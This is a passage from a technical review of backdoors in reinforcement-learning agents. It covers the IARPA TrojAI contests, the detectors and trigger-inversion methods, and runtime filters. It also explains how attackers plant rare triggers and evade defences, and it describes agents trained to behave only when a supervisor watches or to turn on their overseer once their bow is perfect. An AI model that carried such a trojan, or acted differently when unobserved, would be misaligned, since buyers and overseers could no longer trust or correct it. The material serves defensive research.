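A customer who has someone else train a robot usually receives only the finished network. The supplier keeps the simulator, rewards and training data, so the customer has to look for a trojan in the network itself. TrojAI, a programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, ran contests to test how well detectors can do this. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme began in 2020 and added a second phase in 2022. Its contests covered image classifiers, language models and malware detectors, and four rounds in 2023 and 2024 used reinforcement learning agents.

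Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory designed the agents and their trojans, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the contests. Teams received example agents, labelled clean or trojaned, and used them to write detectors. NIST then ran the detectors on agents it had withheld.

### Lava, coloured walls and moving blocks

The designers avoided images because the grey square in *TrojDRL* worked much like the triggers the programme had already used in image classifiers. Three of their environments are based on MiniGrid, the gridworld in which Fuhrer and colleagues tested boosted trees. The agent sees the 7-by-7 block of tiles in front of it as numbers that represent properties such as each tile's type and colour. In the fourth environment, a simulated vehicle senses its surroundings with lidar. Because none of these agents saw images,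 the contest results don't directly apply to agents that do, such as those trained on Atari frames.

In LavaWorld, the agent has to cross a room from the top left corner to a green goal at the bottom right. A line of lava with a single gap divides the room, and stepping into the lava is fatal. The trigger either multiplies every number in the observation by a constant or adds a constant to each one. The untampered environment never produces such values, so this trigger is out-of-distribution.

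Randomized LavaWorld scatters ten lava tiles around the room, so the cross of five lava tiles mentioned in the first section can serve as an in-distribution trigger. By a rough calculation, a complete cross would appear by chance in about one in several thousand levels.

An in-distribution trigger has to be rare to stay hidden. Ashcraft and Karra had earlier planted such a trigger in a game where four agents chase and surround a fifth. The trigger was the position one step short of surrounding the fifth agent, and the retrained agent kept returning to that position without completing the capture. Nearly every successful chase passes through that position, so such an agent would probably fail an ordinary test.

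In Colorful Memory, the agent starts in a room with either a key or a ball, walks down a corridor and chooses between a key and a ball at the far end. It earns a reward for choosing the object that matches the first. It never sees all three objects at once, so its network includes a recurrent part, which carries information from one step to the next. The wall tiles take one of six colours at random in each episode. The trigger makes the agent choose the wrong object, and is a particular colouring of nine tiles at the end of the corridor, of three tiles in the starting room, or of both sets.

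A trigger with more tiles is harder for a tester to find by chance. Three tiles have only 216 possible colourings, while nine have 6⁹, or about 10 million. In 500 ordinary episodes, a tester would have about a 90% chance of seeing a three-tile trigger at least once, but only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of seeing a nine-tile one.

The fourth environment, Modified Safety Gymnasium, simulates the physics of a three-wheeled vehicle. The vehicle has to reach a green target and avoid a red hazard while blocks move around the vehicle. Its lidar measures the direction and distance of each kind of object. The trojaned vehicle drives to the hazard when two blocks keep fixed positions relative to it, for example one on each side.

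### Reversing the reward

In the two lava environments, an agent that reaches the goal at step t, in an episode of at most T steps, earns

R = 1 − 0.9·t/T

and everything else earns 0. With T = 250, reaching the goal after 25 steps earns 0.91. When the trigger is present, the agent earns this amount for stepping into lava instead, and the goal earns 0. In Randomized LavaWorld, the lava has to be part of the cross, and the changed reward stays in force until the end of the episode, even if the cross goes out of view.

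Ashcraft and colleagues describe the rule this way in words, as do Reese and colleagues, but the formula in both papers doesn't match. It replaces R with 1 − R wherever R is positive, which would leave the reward for lava at 0 and give a small reward for the goal. The agents presumably trained under the verbal rule, since they averaged rewards of 0.90 to 0.95 by stepping into lava when the trigger was present.

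Colorful Memory swaps which object earns the reward. The vehicle's reward needs more explanation because it also gives guidance at every step:

(progress towards the target) − ½·α·(progress towards the hazard)

The weight α is 0 when the hazard is at least one unit away and rises to 1 as the vehicle reaches it, so the hazard matters only at close range. The trigger swaps the target and the hazard in this formula, along with the bonus and the penalty for reaching them.

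### What the agents learned

In the MiniGrid environments, the researchers trained each trojaned agent with PPO in ten copies of the environment at once, two of them poisoned. In the last column of the results table, a run counts as successful if the agent carried out the planted behaviour in at least 95% of triggered episodes.

| Environment | Trojaned agents: success at the normal task | Trojaned agents: planted behaviour with trigger | Clean agents: same triggered test | Training runs that learned the trojan |
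|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 98–99% | 98% | not measured | 242 of 450 (54%) |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 100% | 93% | 23–25% | 99 of 741 (13%) |
| Colorful Memory | 100% | 100% | 2–5% | 242 of 360 (67%) |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 98% | 98% | 3–4% | 239 of 240 (over 99%) |

The success rates for the three MiniGrid environments come from agents that Ashcraft and colleagues selected because they had learned well, so the last column is a better guide to how hard the trojans were to plant. The lava cross was the hardest, even though every clean agent learned to cross the same room. This difficulty does little to protect a buyer, because an attacker can discard the failed runs and deliver one that worked. In-distribution triggers aren't always hard to plant, though. The vehicle's trigger was also in-distribution, at least for a network that sees one moment at a time, and almost every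 run learned it.

The 23–25% for clean lava agents probably reflects the scoring rule described in the first section, which counts reaching the goal as correct if the cross never came into view. Their 100% success in ordinary episodes supports this, because it suggests they did not often walk into lava.

The same scoring slightly overstates how often the trojaned agents obey the trigger. Suppose they also missed the cross in about 24% of episodes and always reached the goal in those. Then 69 of their 93 percentage points came from the remaining 76% of episodes, so they obeyed the trigger in about 91% of the episodes where they saw it. This problem doesn't arise in Colorful Memory, because the agent can't reach either object without seeing the trigger. Clean agents scored only 2% to 5% there.

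A different problem arose in Colorful Memory, where trojaned agents often chose the wrong object when the trigger was absent, particularly when the wall colours happened to resemble it. The network had probably learned a shortcut for recognizing the trigger. An agent that checks only three of the nine tiles will respond to every real trigger and mistake random colours for it in only 1 in 216 clean episodes, so ordinary training does little to make it check the other six.

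Ashcraft and colleagues reduced these errors by making half of the clean training environments near-misses, in which a few tiles of the trigger had the wrong colour. If a near-miss changes two of the nine tiles, there is a 42% chance that both changes fall outside the three tiles the agent checks. The agent then chooses the wrong object and loses its reward, which gives it a strong incentive to check more tiles. Varied training also worked against accidental cues in CoinRun and the mazes, where it separated the cue from the reward. Here it made the trojan more precise and therefore harder to discover by accident.

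### Looking for a trojan in the weights

A detector can search for a trojan without knowing its trigger. One method, weight analysis, examines the network's weights without running the agent. A trojan changes some of these weights, sometimes in a recognizable pattern. For example, if a trojan makes an image classifier assign every image with the trigger to one class, the weights leading to that class tend to have an unusually large sum. This is because the classifier has to assign images of every kind to that class when the trigger is present, not just images that belong there.

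Patterns in an agent's network are rarely so easy to interpret, so detectors learn them from examples. The detector calculates summary numbers for each layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, along with singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns from labelled agents which combinations of these numbers go with trojans.

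Two neurons in the same layer can swap places, along with all their connections, without changing what the network does. The swap moves individual weights to different positions, which makes them hard to compare across networks, but it doesn't change summary statistics such as the average or largest weight.

Reese and colleagues report that a detector of this kind, built by the International Computer Science Institute, had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in LavaWorld and 0.95 in Randomized LavaWorld. It took about 10 minutes to examine all the agents in the LavaWorld round and about 17 minutes in the Randomized LavaWorld round.

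A simpler detector selects up to 1,000 individual weights that best separate the labelled agents and combines them with logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of selected weights in the agent being tested, p is the estimated probability that the agent has a trojan, and w and b are numbers learned from the labelled agents. This detector ranked the LavaWorld agents almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00. In Randomized LavaWorld its ROC-AUC was 0.89, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, the same as it would be if every agent were given a 50% probability.

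These results may not carry over to larger agents. The contest networks were tiny, some with layers of only 32 neurons. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis tended to work less well as networks grew, probably because a large network can spread a trojan over many small changes. They advise caution about this trend because larger networks also give a detector more features to sort through.

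A weight-based detector could also learn a shortcut. The researchers stopped training a clean LavaWorld agent once it had mastered the normal task, but a trojaned agent had to master both the task and the planted behaviour. Trojaned agents may therefore have trained for longer, and a detector could pick up signs of longer training instead of the trojan. In Colorful Memory, 86% of trojaned runs learned the normal task, compared with 50% of clean runs, and Ashcraft and colleagues suggest extra training as a possible reason. Adding clean agents that had trained just as long would help test whether a detector relies on training length.

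### Looking for a trojan in how an agent evaluates observations

*Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that runs the agent but doesn't need the trigger either. The team, from the research institute SRI International and Boston University, reasoned that a trojan may distort how an agent evaluates even ordinary observations. For instance, a clean LavaWorld agent learns to rate stepping forward very poorly when lava is ahead, but an agent that was sometimes rewarded for entering lava may not.

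The detector measures this with the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly:

J(k, i) = ∂(output k) / ∂(input i)

The outputs are the logits for the actions and the critic's value estimate. If raising the input for the tile ahead by 0.1 lowers a clean agent's logit for "forward" by 0.2, the entry in the table is −2. If the same change does not change a trojaned agent's logit, that agent's entry is 0. The method is closely related to the saliency maps in the second section, except that the result goes to a classifier instead of a person.

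The researchers calculate the Jacobian for many clean observations, along with a measure of how uncertain the agent is about which action to take. They feed both to a neural network trained on labelled agents to tell clean agents from trojaned ones. The network's output doesn't depend on the order of the observations.

According to Reese and colleagues, the method reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in LavaWorld and 0.98 in Randomized LavaWorld, without tuning for the second environment. This matters because a real buyer is unlikely to have labelled agents from the same environment with the same kind of trigger. Acharya and colleagues report that the method also works on modified network designs.

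"Universal" is still a strong word. The two lava environments use similar tiles, and in both the trojan makes the agent walk into something that clean agents always avoid. The Colorful Memory trojan makes an agent choose the wrong one of two objects, and either could be the right choice in an ordinary episode, so a missing aversion would be a less obvious clue there. Other teams tried to reconstruct the trigger itself, an approach called trigger inversion, which the next section covers.

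### The scores and what they leave out

Reese and colleagues give average scores for three of the four rounds:

| Round | Agents | Submissions included | Mean ROC-AUC | Highest mean for one team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld (August 2023) | 296 | 19 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Colorful Memory (September 2024) | 48 | 17 | 0.947 | 0.981 |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium (October 2024) | 80 | 8 | 0.950 | 0.999 |

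These averages describe the better detectors, because the analysis included a submission only if it examined more than half of the agents, had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85, and had a cross-entropy below 0.5. The averages therefore could not fall below 0.85. Teams with more submissions also count for more. In the vehicle round, one team with a mean of 0.932 made five of the eight submissions, and weighting teams equally would raise the average to about 0.97.

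The differences between rounds are less meaningful than they look. If the 48 memory agents were split evenly between clean and trojaned, a detector that ranked a single trojaned agent below every clean one would lose 1/24, or 0.042, of ROC-AUC, the same as the gap between the averages for the memory and lava rounds.

All the detectors were developed using example agents that a buyer might not have. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023), the dataset record for the Randomized LavaWorld round, describes a set of training agents, a known percentage of which carried a known trigger. NIST released these agents in stages. Majurski (2023) announced in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard* that the round would start with a single example. By the final report, the training set had apparently grown to 222 agents.

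Teams could submit new detectors about twice a day and see how they scored, so they might have gradually fitted their detectors to the hidden test agents. Reese and colleagues checked for this in one image round by comparing scores on the test set with scores on a second hidden set, and found no sign of it. But detectors written for one image round often did poorly on models from another. High scores within a round are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on agents from elsewhere.

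### The agents that were hardest to detect

To find out which agents caused the most errors, NIST's analysts built a decision tree for each detector that predicted, from an agent's characteristics, whether the detector would classify that agent correctly. In Randomized LavaWorld, the trees were too inaccurate to support any conclusions. In the other two rounds they fitted almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the analysts let the trees grow to any depth and scored them on data that included the cases used to build them.

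The simple error counts are more informative. The detectors correctly classified 82% of the Colorful Memory agents with the smaller of two critic networks and 92% of those with the larger. In the vehicle round, they correctly classified 84% of the deeper networks and 95% of the shallower ones, and 85% of the narrow networks and 94% of the wide ones. Small networks were therefore sometimes harder to classify, which doesn't quite match the idea that trojans are hardest to detect in large ones.

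Agents that performed better were also harder to classify. Detectors were 84% accurate on vehicles with a success rate of at least 98.5% at what appears to be the normal task, compared with 94% on the rest. Reese and colleagues also link a high attack success rate to lower accuracy in Colorful Memory. But the half of those agents with a 100% attack success rate were almost certainly the trojaned half, in which case the finding means only that detectors were slightly less accurate on trojaned agents (85%) than on clean ones (89%).

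Some trigger patterns seemed especially hard to detect, but each of these results comes from a single agent. One such agent fooled 12 of the 17 submissions. The detectors also did worse on a larger group, the 16 agents with no trigger at the end of the corridor. They classified 77% of these agents correctly, compared with 92% of the others. These 16 are probably the agents with only the three-tile trigger and their clean counterparts. If so, the trigger that a tester would be most likely to meet by chance was also the hardest to detect.

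### Natural trojans

A detector can also flag a network that nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues found that image classifiers often have natural trojans, the accidental shortcuts described in the first section. A small pattern can then make the classifier mistake images of one class for another, just as a planted trigger would. In the contests, flagging such a network counted as an error.

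A tool called Ex-Ray reduces these errors by comparing the suspicious pattern with the ordinary differences between the two classes. For example, if pictures of two people differ only in their noses, swapping the noses would swap the names a classifier gives them. If a scanner finds a pattern that makes the classifier label the first person as the second, and the classifier responds to that pattern much as it does to the second person's nose, the pattern is probably a natural feature.

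Ex-Ray applies this idea inside the network. It looks for the smallest set of neurons for which swapping their activity between images of two classes also swaps the classifier's answers. It then finds the corresponding set for images with and without the suspicious pattern. If the two sets overlap substantially, Ex-Ray treats the pattern as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved one scanner's accuracy by 17–41% and another's by 25%.

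The evidence for natural trojans comes mainly from image classifiers, but reinforcement learning agents may have them too. If a Pong agent follows its opponent's paddle, an opponent who finds this out could beat it by keeping the paddle still. Ex-Ray would class this weakness as harmless, although the agent's owner would surely want to know about it. Reese and colleagues therefore suggest that some trojan detectors could also help find and fix accidental flaws.

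### A treacherous turn that researchers had to plant

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates with people until it is powerful enough to pursue its own goals. From the outside, this would look much like a trojan whose trigger is the agent's own power. In *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025) tried to make such a turn arise without planting it.

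They used a gridworld that Michaël Trazzi had built from an idea by Stuart Armstrong, with characters from the *Legend of Zelda* games. The agent earns hearts by delivering gems to a shopkeeper. A machine in the room can produce unlimited hearts, but the shopkeeper severely punishes the agent for using it. The agent also has a bow. For the first 100 of 200 steps, a shot at the shopkeeper has a 50% chance of missing, and a miss carries a penalty equivalent to 10 hearts. After that, the bow never misses. The plan that earns the most reward is to deliver gems for 100 steps, then kill the shopkeeper and use the machine.

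Trazzi's own agent learned this plan. It used a simple algorithm that stores a separate Q-value for every situation and action. But the room was the same in every episode, and the agent had memorized one sequence of moves. It failed completely if it started from a different square.

Ashcraft and colleagues randomized the layout, adjusted the rewards so that killing the shopkeeper would always yield more once the bow was perfect, and trained agents with PPO. The treacherous turn never appeared. Agents that learned to deliver gems stopped exploring and kept delivering them after the bow improved.

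This failure is weak evidence about whether treacherous turns can happen. Training with PPO was difficult even on the gem task, and an agent that never shoots the shopkeeper can't learn by trial and error that doing so increases its reward. An agent that could predict the result wouldn't need to learn it that way.

The researchers then planted the behaviour as a trojan, with the perfect bow as the trigger. Half of the training environments never provided the bow and rewarded only gem deliveries. The other half provided it from the start and rewarded only killing the shopkeeper and taking hearts from the machine. The trained agent behaved as intended in every episode of both kinds. When it received the bow partway through an episode, which had never happened in training, it left the shopkeeper alone until then and shot at him afterwards in 88% of episodes. An agent trained to imitate a scripted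 player did so in 89%.

The researchers also used a simpler environment from Google DeepMind, in which a supervisor punishes the agent for taking a forbidden short cut to a goal. The supervisor was present in a random half of the training episodes, and the agent could see whether it was there. The agent learned to take the long way round when the supervisor was present and the short cut when it was absent, with 100% accuracy. Ashcraft and colleagues class this as a trojan rather than a treacherous turn, because training had directly rewarded both behaviours. Anyone who watched the training would have seen the agent misbehave whenever the supervisor was absent, whereas an agent planning a treacherous turn would give no such warning.

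## Reconstructing an unknown trigger and training it out

A detector that examines an agent's weights can show that the agent probably has a trojan, but not what activates it. Trigger inversion is a search for an input pattern that activates the trojan. If the search succeeds, a buyer can add the pattern to the agent's observations to see how the agent behaves, then use it to retrain the agent.

### The smallest patch that forces a label

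The idea comes from image classifiers. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, takes each label in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to almost any image. A patch consists of a mask m, which determines where it covers the image, and a pattern Δ, which determines what it looks like. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

and the search minimizes

(error in predicting the chosen label from x′) + λ·(size of m)

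over a set of clean images, where λ sets how heavily size counts. With a clean classifier, it usually takes a large patch to turn every image into, say, a stop sign. With a trojaned one, the trigger is a small patch that does exactly this. Suppose the smallest patches for five labels cover 55, 50, 60, 65 and 9 pixels. The last is 46 pixels below the median, while the typical deviation is only 5, so that label is suspicious. The defender can then paste the patch onto images, keep the correct labels and retrain the classifier to ignore it.

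An agent's actions can take the place of labels, but the method is then much less effective. Breakout's four actions give only four patch sizes to compare, and a robot that chooses continuous motor forces has no list of actions to go through. Retraining is also harder because, as *TrojDRL* notes, nobody has recorded a correct action for each frame. A patch that forces one action may also do no harm, because a Breakout agent that moves the wrong way once can often recover before the ball comes back.

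### What Neural Cleanse found in Breakout

Both versions of *TrojDRL* report that Neural Cleanse partly succeeded on trojaned Atari agents, although the abstract of the 2019 preprint calls existing defences "not effective". On the Breakout agent with a target action, Neural Cleanse found a patch close to the real grey square, and *TrojDRL* acknowledges that a defender could have recognized it by eye. On the agent with the untargeted trojan, it produced four different patches, one per action, and none was the trigger. That trojan makes the agent act almost at random, so there is no single action for a patch to force.

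Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, got a much worse result with Neural Cleanse on a targeted Breakout trojan. The recovered patch scored 0.296 for how closely it matched the real trigger, where 1 appears to be a perfect match. (The printed formulas would give a perfect match 0, presumably because they omit a subtraction.) They trained their own agent, picked the smallest recovered patch automatically and compared it with the trigger numerically. A patch that looks right to a person could do badly on that test, which may explain the difference. Neural Cleanse can therefore work on an agent with a target action, but the only evidence that it did is one picture.

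### Searching for a patch that raises the value estimate

In *BIRD* (2023), Chen, Guo and colleagues looked for patches that raise the agent's expected reward, regardless of which action they cause. An attacker who plants a trojan by giving extra reward also trains the critic to assign a high value to observations that contain the trigger. This happens even in TrojDRL's untargeted attack, which gave +1 for any action in a marked frame.

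BIRD needs the policy, its critic and a clean copy of the environment. It searches for the change Δ to the observation that maximizes

average of Q(s + Δ, π(s + Δ)) − λ₁·(size of Δ) − λ₂·(roughness of Δ)

over the states the agent visits. Δ can differ from state to state, so the search also covers triggers that move or change shape. Roughness is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, so the two penalties favour small, solid patches over scattered dots. The search could still find a meaningless pattern that inflates the critic's estimate without changing what the agent does. To make this less likely, BIRD doesn't follow the critic's gradient. It samples patches at random, records the value of the actions the agent takes and shifts towards the patches that scored best, much as a policy learns actions by trial and error.

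The next step is an intervention test. The defender runs the agent with and without the recovered patch and calculates

φ = (return with patch − return without) / (largest possible difference in return)

using the environment's real rewards. BIRD calls the agent trojaned if φ is −0.9 or lower. A patch that raises a clean agent's value estimate should help it or make little difference, because real rewards trained its critic. The same patch should ruin a trojaned agent.

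Chen and colleagues tested BIRD in ten environments against three attacks. They used TrojDRL in six Atari games, an attack called Marnet on cooperating teams in the strategy game StarCraft, and an attack called BackdooRL in three physical contests between simulated bodies. In each setting they trained five trojaned and five clean agents and reported the F1 score:

F1 = 2·(trojans caught) / (2·(trojans caught) + trojans missed + false alarms)

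BIRD scored 1.0 in Space Invaders and in one of the two StarCraft settings. Its score of 0.909 in Q*bert means it caught all five trojans and wrongly flagged one clean agent. In You Shall Not Pass, a contest where one humanoid tries to run past another, it scored 0.667, the score it would get by flagging all ten agents. The real trigger lowered the win rate there from 52.8% to 16.5%, well short of the near-total collapse the rule requires. Neural Cleanse did poorly in every setting where the researchers could apply it, but the main Atari tests used untargeted trojans, which it isn't designed to find.

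With only ten agents per setting, one mistake changes the score a lot. All the agents were also well trained, and Chen and colleagues say the threshold would need adjusting for weaker ones.

A trigger also doesn't always raise the value estimate. In the two-door room, the trojaned agent can expect a reward of 1 whether or not the blue lamp is lit, so its critic's estimates don't steer the search toward lighting the lamp. The lava agents in the TrojAI contests are similar, because the trigger mostly changed where they could earn the reward. SleeperNets, which came after BIRD, cancels all later rewards in states marked with the trigger. If a clean state is worth 9 and the same state with the trigger is worth 1, a search for high value would move away from the trigger.

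### Resetting neurons before retraining

In the BIRD experiments, further training in a clean environment did almost nothing to remove the trojan. Afterward, the Breakout agent still scored only 10.6 with the trigger present, compared with 317 without it. The trigger never appears in clean training, so the agent doesn't learn to respond to it differently.

Retraining with the recovered patch works better in principle, but the patch is rarely an exact copy of the trigger, and the agent can learn to ignore the patch while still responding to the trigger. Chen and colleagues found that the patch and the trigger activate many of the same neurons. BIRD therefore shows the agent the recovered patch, picks the 10 to 30 most active neurons and sets their weights to zero. It then retrains the whole policy on the real reward, with the patch present part of the time. A constraint keeps the policy's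 behaviour in clean states close to what it was before.

The table gives the average results for the five trojaned agents in each setting. The Atari figures are game scores and the rest are win rates. QMIX and COMA are the algorithms used to train the StarCraft teams.

| Setting | No trigger, before → after repair | Real trigger, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 → 320 | 8 → 269 |
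| Space Invaders | 610 → 529 | 19 → 543 |
| Q*bert | 13,488 → 13,389 | 150 → 12,694 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 → 1,741 | 146 → 1,686 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 74.4% → 70.2% | 6.5% → 70.9% |
| StarCraft, COMA | 93.0% → 89.2% | 1.3% → 90.7% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52.8% → 48.2% | 16.5% → 46.7% |
| Sumo | 28.9% → 27.2% | 11.2% → 25.1% |
| Run to Goal | 49.7% → 44.2% | 22.5% → 43.1% |

The repair restored most of the lost performance in every case, but it reduced normal performance by up to 13%. Resetting the neurons was essential. After retraining without the reset, the COMA team won only 6.7% of its games with the trigger present.

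### Triggers made of an opponent's moves

An attacker who plays against an agent can trigger a trojan through its own moves, without altering the agent's observations directly, because the agent watches its opponent. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, planted such trojans in simulated wrestlers and runners with human-like or four-legged "ant" bodies. They trained one policy to win and another to lose as quickly as possible, then recorded games in which the agent switched from the first to the second whenever its opponent made a certain sequence of moves. They then trained a single network to imitate the recordings. The network had memory, so it could keep losing after the opponent returned to normal play.

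The trigger was the opponent standing still for a moment. Any opponent might do that, so the trigger is in-distribution. It lowered the trojaned agents' win rates by 17% to 37%, partly by turning wins into ties. Wang and colleagues also found that further ordinary training weakened the trojan without removing it.

A patch search can't find the trigger here because the trigger is a series of movements of unknown length. In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) instead trained a second agent to find the movements. The suspect agent plays normally and doesn't learn. The searching agent acts for 10 steps against a humanoid, or 40 against an ant, and earns the negative of the suspect's reward. It then stands still for 50 steps, which gives a trojaned agent time to fail and rules out the possibility that the searching agent is knocking it over.

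The searching agent gets a reward of +1,000 if the suspect collapses during the pause and −1,000 otherwise. A humanoid collapses when it falls over. Ants are more stable, so an ant counts as collapsed when it earns far less than in 500 runs against an opponent that did nothing. PPO then makes the successful moves more likely. The method needs the suspect's rewards but not its weights or its critic, so a misleading critic wouldn't affect it.

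The starting position affects whether a trojan activates, so Guo and colleagues repeated the search with many random seeds and called an agent trojaned if any search succeeded. They correctly classified all 50 trojaned and 50 clean agents in each of four games. Three seeds were enough to detect every trojan in one experiment, and a single seed detected about 80% in three of the games. However, the lowest success rate they report for ants is 11.6% per seed. At that rate, three seeds would find a trigger less than a third of the time. The low rate probably comes from weaker trojans, which made the agent stand still or move at random instead of losing quickly.

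The clean agents are an important check because an opponent can also learn to beat an agent that nobody has tampered with. The search never found moves that made a clean agent collapse, so Guo and colleagues conclude that the moves it found in trojaned agents were not natural trojans. But the comparison is flawed because every trojaned agent had a network with memory, while the clean agents in three of the four games did not. A network without memory can't keep losing because of something it saw 50 steps earlier, so those clean agents may have avoided collapse partly because of their design. Sumo is the fairest test because both kinds of agent had memory, but its trojans were unusually easy to find. Almost any odd movement triggered them, including those of an untrained searching agent.

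To repair an agent, Guo and colleagues take the episodes in which it collapsed and replace its actions with ones that earn more reward. They then train it to imitate a mixture of these corrected episodes and normal games. In every game, the repaired agents' win rate was at least 3% higher than that of agents given the ordinary further training from *BACKDOORL*. Using about 1,500 recovered triggers gave the best results in most games, but with ants, using more than 1,000 made the repair worse.

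The full search took about six hours per agent on one graphics card, though it usually found a first trigger in under three. The repair took nearly two more hours.

### Finding the trigger in failed episodes

BIRD and PolicyCleanse both let a buyer test an agent before using it. SHINE is for an agent already deployed where an attacker may be exposing it to triggers. It doesn't need a clean environment, but it needs recordings of the agent failing, so it can only help after an attack has begun.

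Yuan and colleagues first train a model to predict an episode's total reward from its time steps. The model gives each step a weight, and the steps with the most weight in failed episodes are the most likely to contain the trigger. SHINE then looks for a single mask for all these frames that hides as much of the image as possible without changing the agent's actions. If the agent still moves right when it can see only the grey square, the square is enough to cause the move. The mask resembles a saliency map, but it must preserve the agent's decisions across many frames at once. SHINE discards any pattern that covers more than a small part of the observation, such as 5%, because a real trigger is likely to be small.

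The recovered patterns closely matched the real triggers, scoring 0.997 in Breakout and at least 0.93 in every game. SHINE then retrains the agent in the environment where it operates, using the recovered pattern to tell clean states from poisoned ones. In Space Invaders, this raised the trojaned agent's score under attack from 108 to 833, and its score without the trigger from 685 to 835. Retraining in the same environment without identifying the trigger gave a score of 639 under attack.

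Some of these gains may come from the extra training alone. In Breakout, the trojaned agent's score under attack rose from 16.4 to 28.6, but a clean agent's score also rose, from 19.5 to 25.0, after the same process.

SHINE comes with a mathematical guarantee that retraining won't change clean performance too much:

|new return − old return| ≤ C · (largest KL divergence in any clean state)

KL divergence measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old one's, and C is a constant. But the algorithm limits only the average divergence, so the new policy can still behave very differently in a few rare states. The algorithm also has to estimate which states are clean. The experiments therefore provide better evidence that SHINE preserves normal play than the theorem does.

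SHINE needs few failed games to reconstruct a trigger. With 20 failed and 180 successful games of Pong, it still recovered the trigger with a score of 0.978. The search took 12 hours on average and retraining took another five, during which an attacker could do more damage unless the owner switched the agent off.

### Attackers who know the defence

Guo and colleagues showed that an attacker can evade PolicyCleanse by making the trojan work slowly. The attacker trains an agent to lose at a certain speed, runs PolicyCleanse on it and adjusts the speed until the search finds nothing. This succeeded in all four games after 10 to 13 rounds. But agents with the evasive trojans took 14% to 59% more steps to fail, and the trojans were at least 19.6% less effective. In three games they did hardly more damage than no trojan. Guo and colleagues argue that attackers would therefore have little reason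 to use them. They tested only one agent per game, though, and acknowledge that a better attack might evade detection without losing its effect.

An attacker could easily try to evade SHINE by moving the trigger around the screen, since SHINE normally looks for a patch in a fixed place. BIRD's search already allows for a moving trigger. But neither team could plant an effective trojan with one. In Space Invaders, Chen and colleagues' moving trigger lowered the score only from 580 to 510, or to 445 with a target action. In Pong, Yuan and colleagues' moving trigger lowered the agent's score by 30.3% with a target action and 1.2% without one. These failures are less reassuring now that Huang and colleagues have planted working trojans in a TurtleBot3, whose camera views the patch on the floor from different distances and angles. Yuan and colleagues describe how SHINE could look for a separate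 mask in each frame, but neither team had a strong moving trigger to test its defence on.

Chen and colleagues also tried to defeat BIRD's repair by training trojaned agents with small weights, so that no neurons would stand out as unusually active. The repair still raised the score under attack from 170 to 512.

BIRD's reliance on the critic may be easier to exploit. As Chen and colleagues point out, a dishonest seller could supply a clean agent's critic with the trojaned policy. An attacker could also plant the trojan by editing a trained policy's weights, as Vyas and colleagues did in 2025. This doesn't change the rewards, so the original critic would not have learned to assign higher values to observations containing the trigger.

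Another of their attacks, TrojanentRL, exploits a flaw in one of the components used to build the agent, and the trojan survives even when the owner retrains the whole model. A defender who recovered the trigger and retrained with the same compromised component could therefore end up with the same trojan.

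## Blocking triggers while the agent runs, from a Breakout test to the defences of 2026

Several defences screen an agent's observations or actions while it runs, without changing its weights. They suit a buyer who can't afford to retrain the agent or doesn't trust the software that would retrain it. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is an early example that puts a filter between the environment and the policy. The filter learns from clean play how observations normally vary, removes any other variation from each new observation, and passes the result to the policy.

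### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

Treat an observation s as a list of D numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. From a set of clean observations, the defender calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are patterns of joint variation, ordered from the most variable to the least. The first d of them span the "safe subspace". If these d patterns are the columns of a matrix U, the filter replaces s with

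s̃ = μ + UUᵀ(s − μ)

This is the closest point to s that the defender can reach by starting from the mean and adding safe patterns. The filter discards the remainder, s − s̃, which lies at right angles to the safe subspace.

Suppose a screen has three pixels. The first shows a brick, the second shows another brick behind it, and the third is in an empty corner. The ball has to break the front brick before it can reach the back one, so clean play produces only (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), which we assume are equally common. The corner pixel is always 0 in these screens, so with d = 2 the safe subspace is the plane where that pixel is 0. If a trigger lights the corner, it turns (0, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 1), and the filter turns it back into (0, 1, 0), so the policy receives the same input as it would without the trigger.

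If the trigger is a missing back brick behind an intact front one, (1, 0, 0), clean play never produces it, but it lies in the same plane, so the filter leaves it unchanged. A stricter filter with d = 1 would hide the trigger by turning it into (1/3, 2/3, 0). But it would do the same to the ordinary observation (0, 1, 0), so the policy could no longer tell whether the front brick was there.

### What the guarantee requires

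Bharti and colleagues proved that the filtered policy's return comes within ε of the best possible, even when an attacker shows the trigger. The proof assumes that the trigger changes only the part of the observation that the filter discards. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024), which uses the same setting, also assumes that the trojaned policy is Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes at most in proportion to the change in the observation. A subspace estimated from limited data is slightly tilted, so a trace of the trigger can get through the filter, and this kind of condition limits how much that trace can change the policy's output.

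The number of clean samples has to grow in proportion to

D / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

Halving ε therefore requires four times as many samples, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 requires 10,000 times as many. An Atari observation of four 84 × 84 frames has 28,224 numbers, so with γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, the bound is about 28 billion samples times an unspecified constant. Experiments with the filter have used tens of thousands of samples, so evidence that it works with a practical amount of data has to come from them rather than from the bound.

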